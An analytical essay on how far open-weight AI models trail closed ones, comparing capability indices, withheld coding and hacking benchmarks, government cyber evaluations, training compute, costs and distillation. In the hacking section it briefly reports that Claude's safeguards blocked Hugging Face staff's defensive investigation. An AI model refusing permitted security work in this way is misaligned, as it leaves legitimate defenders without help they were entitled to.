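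On 3 December, the best American open-weight model was Ergo, released two days earlier. It scored 323, matching Claude Fable 5, and lagged the frontier by 177 days. The best Chinese open-weight model lagged by 93 days. An organisation that could not or would not use Chinese models therefore faced a lag of about six months, nearly twice the headline figure.

Different indices can give quite different lags for the same open model. The table compares each model's lag at release on the ECI, calculated from Epoch AI's May 2026 scores using the strict rule, with its lag on an Artificial Analysis index. The Artificial Analysis figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a chart based on the Intelligence Index, and the other two come from Raschka.

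| Open model | Weights released | Lag on the ECI | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 33 days | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 105 days | about 300 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 34 days | 130 days |

The disagreement about DeepSeek-R1 is over whether it matched the full version of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, or only the preview version from September. R1 scored well above the preview on the ECI and within three points of the full version. Raschka's figure of 130 days is the time between the preview's release and R1's. People who used both models could reasonably have argued for either answer.

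Mozilla measured the lag in a more tangible unit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about twelve hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the trade-off between this measure and the ECI. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie its scores to anything outside them, but this makes a score of 155 points harder for an employer to interpret than twelve hours of work.

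Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's results for open and closed models and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. It also estimated that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models would handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as open models can. When the best closed models can manage a twelve-hour task, open ones would manage one of about seven hours. Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction of METR's method, so its agreement with Epoch AI's estimate of four months is encouraging but may be partly luck.

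Another way to measure the lag is to look at each benchmark separately instead of using a combined score. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks set thresholds on each one, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. The comparison kept about 110 of these intervals and excluded cases in which an important model had probably not been tested. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones.

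### Seventy-one days or sixteen months

Two estimates of the lag for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B differ widely, though both are correct. Raschka puts the model 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. Epoch AI found, in a study Time reported on in November 2024, that it took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Ben Cottier, who led the study, put the general lag of open models at about a year.

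The 16 months run from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Llama's in July 2024, and measure how long GPT-4 kept its lead over open models. Raschka's 71 days run from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 to the same Llama release, and measure how old a closed model's score was when an open model reached it. Llama passed both closed models at once, or came close enough to count as passing them.

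The two answers are so far apart because closed models had improved slowly in between. When closed models improve slowly, an open developer that catches up with an old one is also close to the newest. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the first GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.96 and GPT-4o has 128.91, a rise of about 3 points in 14 months. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by more than 8 points in under nine months.

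The measured lag also varies with revisions to the index and the rule for deciding when models match. In the October 2025 table, Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly below GPT-4o, and the strict rule gives a lag of 71 days, the same as Raschka's figure. By May 2026, a refit had put Llama 0.14 points above GPT-4o, so the first closed model to match it became Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the lag fell to 33 days. Under its more generous rule, Epoch AI rated Llama level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, which means no lag. The length of GPT-4's lead is also uncertain. If a statistical tie counts as a match, DeepSeek-V2 ended that lead after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126.

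The choice between these two questions matters most for recent models. Assigning each lag to the date of the closed release measures how quickly open developers catch up with each new closed model, but it leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet. For 2026, the average would include Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched in 64 days, but not Fable 5.2, which no open model had matched by 3 December. Because the average would include quick catch-ups and miss slow ones, the lag would seem to shrink towards the present even if nothing had changed. Assigning each lag to the date of the open release avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how long today's closed models will keep their lead, which a company deciding whether to wait for an open model would like to know.

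### Why the true lag may be longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. The first is that developers can train for public benchmarks, even without copying the answers into the training data. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark and train a model on those. The score then rises faster than the model's usefulness.

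Closed developers can also train their models for public tests, so the practice changes the measured lag only if one side does more of it. The comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that open developers do, because the lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks, where developers can't see the questions, as on public ones. If both sides trained equally hard for public tests, the two lags should be about the same.

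Some of that difference may come from the testing itself. To keep private questions private, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. A host that sets up the model badly can lower its score, and the tester may not notice. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and such access would raise closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject matter very well, because all of its reasoning benchmarks were private. I expect the real lag on private tests to be somewhat under eight to ten months, though still longer than on public ones.

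Epoch AI's second reason is that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Raschka adds that they may have reached a given score before the public could see it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that at most 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the public release of Fable. Adding this delay to Ergo's lag at release gives at most 289 days between the end of Anthropic's training and the day an American open model reached the same score. Amazon also needed time between training and release, so the gap between the dates when the two laboratories finished training would be shorter.

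The public lag is the right measure for prices, because customers can only buy models that are on sale. But it leaves out the private lead, which matters when a laboratory uses an unreleased model for its own research and benefits from it months before any customer or competitor does.

### Luck and missing scores

Other errors can make the lag look too long. Every test result includes some chance, and the first model to pass a threshold is more likely than most to have scored above its true ability. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent. A closed model that would average 48 per cent over repeated tests happens to score 50, and one that would average 52 per cent comes out three months later. The lag is then measured from a date three months too early. Open models can also score too high by chance, but many benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances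 to pass a threshold early.

Missing scores can make the estimated lag too long or too short. Epoch AI gives an open model an ECI only once it has enough benchmark results, and until then the model cannot narrow the measured gap. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, but it still had no ECI in the table published at the end of May. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 had no scores yet. A missing closed model can make the gap look smaller, because it may have reached the same capability earlier than the closed models that have scores.

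A combined score also averages skills that may be improving at different rates, so the lag in a single field such as hacking can be quite different from the overall lag.

### Whether the lag is changing

Epoch AI's average estimate of the lag rose slightly, from 3.5 months in its October study to four in its May study, but the difference is too small to mean much. Four months is well within the October estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The October average also gave equal weight to each level of capability, while the May average gave equal weight to each day.

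Other studies disagree more sharply. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and later falls to between 2 and 3.5 months, with a low of 2.2 months when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks. The two accounts of that winter are compatible, because DeepSeek could have closed much of the gap in the few weeks between V3 and R1, but their accounts of the following year and a half conflict.

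Cloutier and colleagues think the lag moves in cycles. A closed laboratory finds a new way to make models more capable and jumps ahead, then others work out how it did so. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use a different set of benchmarks for each, because old benchmarks stop distinguishing between new models. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, an open model took 8.5 months to match the first closed one. In the agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

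Three eras are a small sample from which to infer a rule, and the last figure depends on where the era starts. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is much less than a halving. If progress does run in cycles, a short lag late in one era is also weak evidence about the next, because a new discovery could widen the gap again.

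Mozilla's figures also suggest that the lag is shrinking. In its fit, the task length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models, which are 0.8 of a doubling behind, would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla makes no such forecast, and small errors in either doubling time would change the date considerably.

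Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how much a forecast depends on the index. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, an AI company, and wrote the post around June 2026. He found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and extended the trend in a straight line, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. He did not take the date very seriously. When he repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period.

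Coding accounts for much of the difference. On the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other measures the lag grew moderately. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore show open models catching up quickly, while one with a broader mix may show no change. This probably explains some of the disagreement between the other studies. Taken together, the studies don't support a steady trend in either direction.

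Raschka published his figures on the day Dborin's trend line for the gap reached zero, and they put the best open model about three months behind. By that measure, Dborin's other estimate, a flat average of just under five months, was closer, missing by a little under two months instead of three. This is not an exact test of the forecast, because Raschka used the Progress Index and Dborin used the Intelligence Index.

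## The lag on particular skills and withheld tasks

Few customers need a model that is good at everything, and a combined index can mislead those who need a particular skill. Suppose a closed model scores 60 per cent on a coding test and 60 per cent on a test of reading photographs, and a month later an open model scores 75 and 45. An index that weights both tests equally puts the open model a month behind, because the averages are the same, even if closed models passed 45 per cent on photographs a year earlier. The statistical indices have a similar problem, because they fit a single ability to each model and treat an unusually weak skill as error.

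Public test questions can also hide a gap, because developers can train for them. Training for a withheld test is much harder because its owner never publishes the questions, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

### Software tasks that developers had not seen

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier. Most of the tests were public, but CAISI wrote one test itself, PortBench, and has not published it. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language, and CAISI runs hidden checks on the result. The table also includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) evaluated in a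 separate report of 1 May.

| Score, per cent | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, rewriting programs (withheld) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in code | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience, olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
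| OTIS AIME 2025, school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points at fixing faults in public code and by 36 points on PortBench. Both tests are about software, so subject matter can't explain much of the difference between these gaps. Z.ai had placed its model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Bad hosting is unlikely to explain the low score, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests. The mathematics test can't show much of a gap, because every model scored at least 97 per cent.

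*Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a larger comparison, covering Ergo, seven other open-weight models and five closed ones on twelve tests. Amazon drew three of the tests from work in its own businesses, which range from retail to chip design, and says it keeps the data for those tests out of training. The last column of this table gives the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, to show how much closed models have improved since then.

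| Test | Best open model | Best closed model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (withheld) | Ergo, 65.4 | Opus 5.5, 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Code Quality (withheld) | Ergo, 32.1 | Fable 5.2, 51.6 | 22.4 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (withheld) | Ergo, 20.5 | Fable 5.2, 72.6 | 7.3 |
| DeepSWE | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 | 13.1 |
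| FrontierSWE v2 | Ergo, 31.5 | Fable 5.2, 69.9 | 9.3 |
| ProgramBench | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24.1 | Opus 5.5, 68.8 | 10.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Fable 5.2, 70.2 | 6.3 |
| FrontierML | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 29.6 | Opus 5.5, 57.5 | 6.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 73.3 | Fable 5.2, 76.4 | 47.3 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 89.0 | Opus 5.5, 90.8 | 83.3 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (rating points) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1672 | Opus 5.5, 1797 | 1135 |

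On AI SWE, the withheld software test, Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 65.4 per cent for Ergo and 58.6 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap is wider on Terminal-Bench Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9 and the best open model, Kimi, scored 35.7.

The best open model beat GPT-5.5 on all twelve tests, so the lag on each is at most about seven months if no older public model did better than GPT-5.5. But closed models improved far more on some tests than on others during those months. On AI SWE, the best closed score is 30 points above GPT-5.5's, and Ergo has closed a third of that gap. On Ultra Long Horizon, the best closed score is 65 points above GPT-5.5's, and Ergo has closed a fifth of the gap. Lags of similar length can therefore leave an open model completing most tasks in one field and failing most in another.

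DeepSWE is weak evidence against the lag, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in the comparison there. The test barely separates two generations of OpenAI's models, so it is unlikely to separate open models from closed ones. GPT-6 Astra scored only two points more than GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE, but more than ten times as much on Terminal-Bench Science. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through typed commands, is better evidence of parity, because the newest closed models far outscored GPT-5.5 there and Kimi kept up with them. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Amazon measured Kimi's score at 63.3, close to Moonshot's own figure of 65.7.

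Harder versions of the same tests also help show where open models are really close to closed ones. Mozilla reported in September that Kimi K3 scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, against 86.6 for Fable 5. On version 2, their successors scored 29.3 and 69.9. The gap grew from about five points to about forty, though the models had changed as well as the test. Kimi K3 was half a point behind OpenAI's Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still within two points of the best closed model on version 4.0.

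Amazon sells Ergo as a service and produced 119 of the 156 scores itself. The rest come from independent leaderboards. Some rows mix scores from both sources, so part of a gap between models may come from differences in how people ran the test. Amazon's ranking of the open models deserves particular caution, because Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three withheld tests but lost to it on eight of the nine public ones. Moonshot may have trained harder for public tests, or Amazon may have built Ergo for the kind of work Amazon does, which would help on its withheld tasks even if Ergo never saw them.

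*Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an outside ranking of agents in which Ergo is fourth among open models and 32nd overall. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) quotes the Amazon executive Peter DeSantis as saying Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close. That description is fair for Ergo's DeepSWE score but hard to reconcile with its Ultra Long Horizon score. Amazon had good reason to make Ergo look strong, so the scores that show it far behind closed models are easier to believe than those that show it ahead of Kimi.

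The table also shows how much the best open scores depend on Moonshot. Without its models, the best open score would fall from 63.3 to 46.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and from 35.7 to 21.3 on Terminal-Bench Science. Ergo has the next-best open score on both. On DeepSWE, the best open score would fall by less than four points.

### Hacking

Governments take a particular interest in hacking, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

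The lower figure comes from 70 self-contained tasks. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest usually need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In separate tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking.

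The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, and V4-Pro did worse than another closed model that was seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon scores make the second explanation plausible, since open models struggled there with work unrelated to hacking.

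AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 later in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the leading US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the US average on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about known software flaws.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
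|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, per cent | 24 | 32 | 76 |
| Steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulation in one attempt out of ten. The two most reliable closed models managed it in six and seven.

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests to measure the most the models could do, but ordinary customers can't do that. For a defender without special access, the gap in practice may therefore be much smaller than the measured one, or may even favour the open model, as Hugging Face's staff found when Claude's safeguards blocked their investigation in July.

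In October, Epoch AI published its own estimate, using a cyber index that combines about fifteen benchmarks in much the same way as its general index. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model can exploit flaws. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the cyber index, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The average lag on the general index was four months, or six under the stricter rule for a match, so open models may not be much further behind in hacking than they are in general.

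GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, yet its estimated lag of six to seven months is at the top of the range that AISI gave for the older models. The two estimates use different tests, but the closed models had also improved. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its July figures did not predict whether open models would make similar gains.

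A lag of this size matters more when capabilities improve quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks closed models can do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a closed model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open model can, and one with a seven-month lead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

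A developer can also change one skill sharply without building a new base model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the gains to further training in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The model's scores for exploiting software flaws more than doubled. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured a similar gain, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding flaws but trailed both on ExploitBench.

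Outside testers were impressed by GLM-5.3 but did not find that it matched the leading models. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still below those of the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

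Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit flaws before publishing the weights, as Maier describes. A low hacking score for that model therefore partly reflects Moonshot's choice and is weak evidence of how far behind the company is.

### Pictures, long documents and office work

Evidence outside software is thinner. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a September test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture being assembled. Scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. If the rise had been steady, an open model seven months behind would have scored about 44 per cent when the best closed one scored 80. Three pieces of furniture are a narrow basis for judging vision in general, but the result suggests that the gap isn't confined to code.

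In one test in Mozilla's compilation, models had to find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, found 89 per cent of them, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one, found 41 per cent. A customer with long contracts to search has reason to take this gap seriously. But the comparison covers only one model of each kind, V4-Pro is no longer among the strongest open models, and Mozilla relies mostly on tests run by the companies themselves.

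Open models do best at front-end coding, building the pages and buttons that users see. Kimi K3 entered LMArena's front-end ranking in first place and led in six of its seven categories. Developers vote there without knowing which model produced which page. They probably favor pages that look good and work right away, and they may overlook code that is hard to maintain. On Amazon's withheld test of code quality, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 51.6.

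The results for professional knowledge work conflict. Mozilla puts Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on GDPval-AA v2, which on the usual formula means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. But in Amazon's run of version 1.0, the newer Fable 5.2 scored below six of the eight open models. Twelve of the thirteen models scored between 81 and 91, so that version may be too easy to rank them. Briefcase-AA, whose scores all come from an outside leaderboard, separates the models better. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 125 points, which means winning about two comparisons in three, but Kimi led GPT-6 Astra by 102. A firm that switched from OpenAI to Kimi might lose nothing on this kind of work, but one that switched from Anthropic would probably lose some quality.

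### Work that can move to open models

Open models can already take over most front-end coding, well-defined command-line work and many routine office tasks. They can't yet replace the best closed models on long software projects, scientific computing or searches through very long documents. Developers of closed models can still charge a premium for that work.

The boundary also depends on how easily a customer can check the result. Ergo solves about two-thirds of Amazon's AI SWE tasks at the first attempt. If an automatic check catches the failures, the customer can try again or pass the hard cases to a closed model. Ergo scores 20.5 per cent on Ultra Long Horizon, so it would need about five attempts for each success, and more if it kept failing the same tasks. Someone would also have to identify the successful attempt, which takes a lot of effort when the work is long.

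Open-weight models can be much cheaper than closed ones on tasks that both can do. AISI compared Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was far greater between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28.

None of these scores measures how much staff time a model saves after subtracting the time spent correcting its mistakes. The simulated networks have no defenders, so success there is weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company. The evaluators mostly tested open models as released, with little tuning, and AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimated them for this reason. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on its own records might get better results than these tests suggest, or might make the model worse at something else.

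## What open models cost to train, and how far they depend on closed ones

Moonshot and DeepSeek have stayed within months of the leading closed developers while using far less computing power. They keep that advantage if it comes from designing more efficient models, but if it comes from training on a rival's outputs, they need the rival to keep selling access.

### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train individual models and labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative". This table gives a selection in units of 10^24 (a trillion trillion) FLOP.

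| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute | Label | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | January 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 1 |
| Grok 3 | Closed | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 8 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 119 |
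| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 1.4 |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. For xAI's Grok 4, the ratios are about 119 and 86. The compute figures for both closed models are speculative, so these ratios could be several times too high or too low. A comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five weeks apart, is firmer. Claude took about eight times as much compute and scored 2.3 points higher in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's capability index.

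More compute doesn't always produce a better model. Kimi K2.5 used about one eighty-sixth as much compute as Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on the same index, though it came out six and a half months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that xAI's models were probably inefficient for their size, which makes GPT-5 a better comparison. According to the essay, Anthropic's total spending on compute in 2025 was over ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

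For the 2026 flagships the record is thin. Epoch AI's May table has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. But anyone can estimate an open model's compute if its developer publishes two numbers, because training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 trillion trillion FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 trillion trillion. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro. The formula gives 9.7 trillion trillion FLOP for that model, a little over twice the figure for V3.2, excluding the later stages of training. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it took about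 21 trillion trillion FLOP, as much as GPT-4 did in 2023.

Without public figures for the closed flagships, outsiders can't tell whether the ratio has grown since GPT-5. The number of very large training runs has certainly grown. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 100 trillion trillion FLOP of training compute, ten times the estimate for V4-Pro. If the trend Epoch AI extrapolated holds, around 30 models would be above that threshold by the start of 2027.

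### The $5.6 million model

In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. It multiplied 2.8 million hours of processor time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said in its report that the total left out earlier research and experiments. Many people still took the figure for the full cost of creating a leading AI model.

As a price for the final run, the figure is believable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money like this:

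cost = FLOP / (processor's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × hourly rent

DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu put the processor's peak speed for such arithmetic at about 1,500 trillion operations a second. If the run achieved a quarter of that speed and each processor rented for $2 an hour, it would have cost $5.0 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for speed and rent give a cost of about $3 million to $12 million. At the same middle values but with slower 16-bit arithmetic, Kimi K2.5's run would have cost about $13 million.

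The research before a final run costs much more than the run itself. Denain and Wu used MiniMax's and Z.ai's stock-market filings and an earlier estimate for OpenAI to work out how much of each company's research and development (R&D) computing went into the final runs of released models. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share in final runs | Final runs |
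|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. If DeepSeek divided its computing budget in similar proportions, V3's $5.6 million training run implies between $25 million and $58 million of R&D computing. That excludes salaries. Junior researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI.

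Few organisations could pay for the years of research that make a large training run worth doing, even though many could pay for the run itself. If a leading open developer stopped, a replacement would need hundreds of millions of dollars a year, unless it could get the research more cheaply from someone else.

### Where the savings come from

Developers that are behind can learn from what others publish. DeepSeek's V4 paper, for example, describes how the model compresses its record of earlier text. When processing a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 did, and a tenth of the memory for that record. Any competitor, including OpenAI, can copy the compression method.

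A good team can often reconstruct a method that was never published. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team, with only an outline of how AlphaFold 2 worked, took seven months to build a rival to it. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The academics' system scored 80 on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used perhaps half the compute. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But rich laboratories copy too, possibly faster. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method in about two weeks. It doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, because the leader can also copy the follower's ideas and the follower still needs months for its own training run.

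The most obvious saving comes from sparse architectures, which use only a few of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro activates 3 per cent of its 1.6 trillion parameters, so each token takes about a thirty-third of the arithmetic needed to use them all. The real saving is smaller, because a sparse model is less capable than a model of the same size that uses every parameter. Closed developers can build sparse models too, so sparsity explains why open training runs are cheap in absolute terms better than it explains how open developers overcome a disadvantage.

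The filings suggest that followers still run most of their own experiments. Final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing, so a follower that skipped every experiment would spend about a tenth as much. For each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $10.40 on R&D computing in total, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. By this measure, Z.ai saved about a fifth compared with OpenAI, and MiniMax somewhat more than half. MiniMax's saving is doubtful, because about 40 per cent of its final-run spending went on a video generator. Without the video models, final runs fall to about 12 per cent of its total, much like Z.ai's share. That adjustment goes too far, because the total still includes video research.

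Followers also need less compute than the leader because training methods improve across the field over time. DeepSeek-V3.2 came two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index with a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer that reaches the leader's level six months later needs about 58 per cent of the compute the leader used.

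### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's full list of probabilities for every next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so anyone distilling one has to train on its answers instead. Developers also distill their own models, so the word "distillation" in a technical paper isn't evidence that anyone copied a competitor. DeepSeek, for example, built V4 by training separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilling all of them into one.

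The best public measurements come from DeepSeek's own R1, whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into smaller Qwen models.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME, school mathematics | GPQA, graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
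| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

With only about 4 billion tokens of examples, DeepSeek trained students that kept between about a third of the teacher's mathematics score, for the smallest, and about nine-tenths, for the largest. But narrow tests overstate the benefits of distillation, so Epoch AI looked for evidence across broader sets of skills. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it could have accounted for at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

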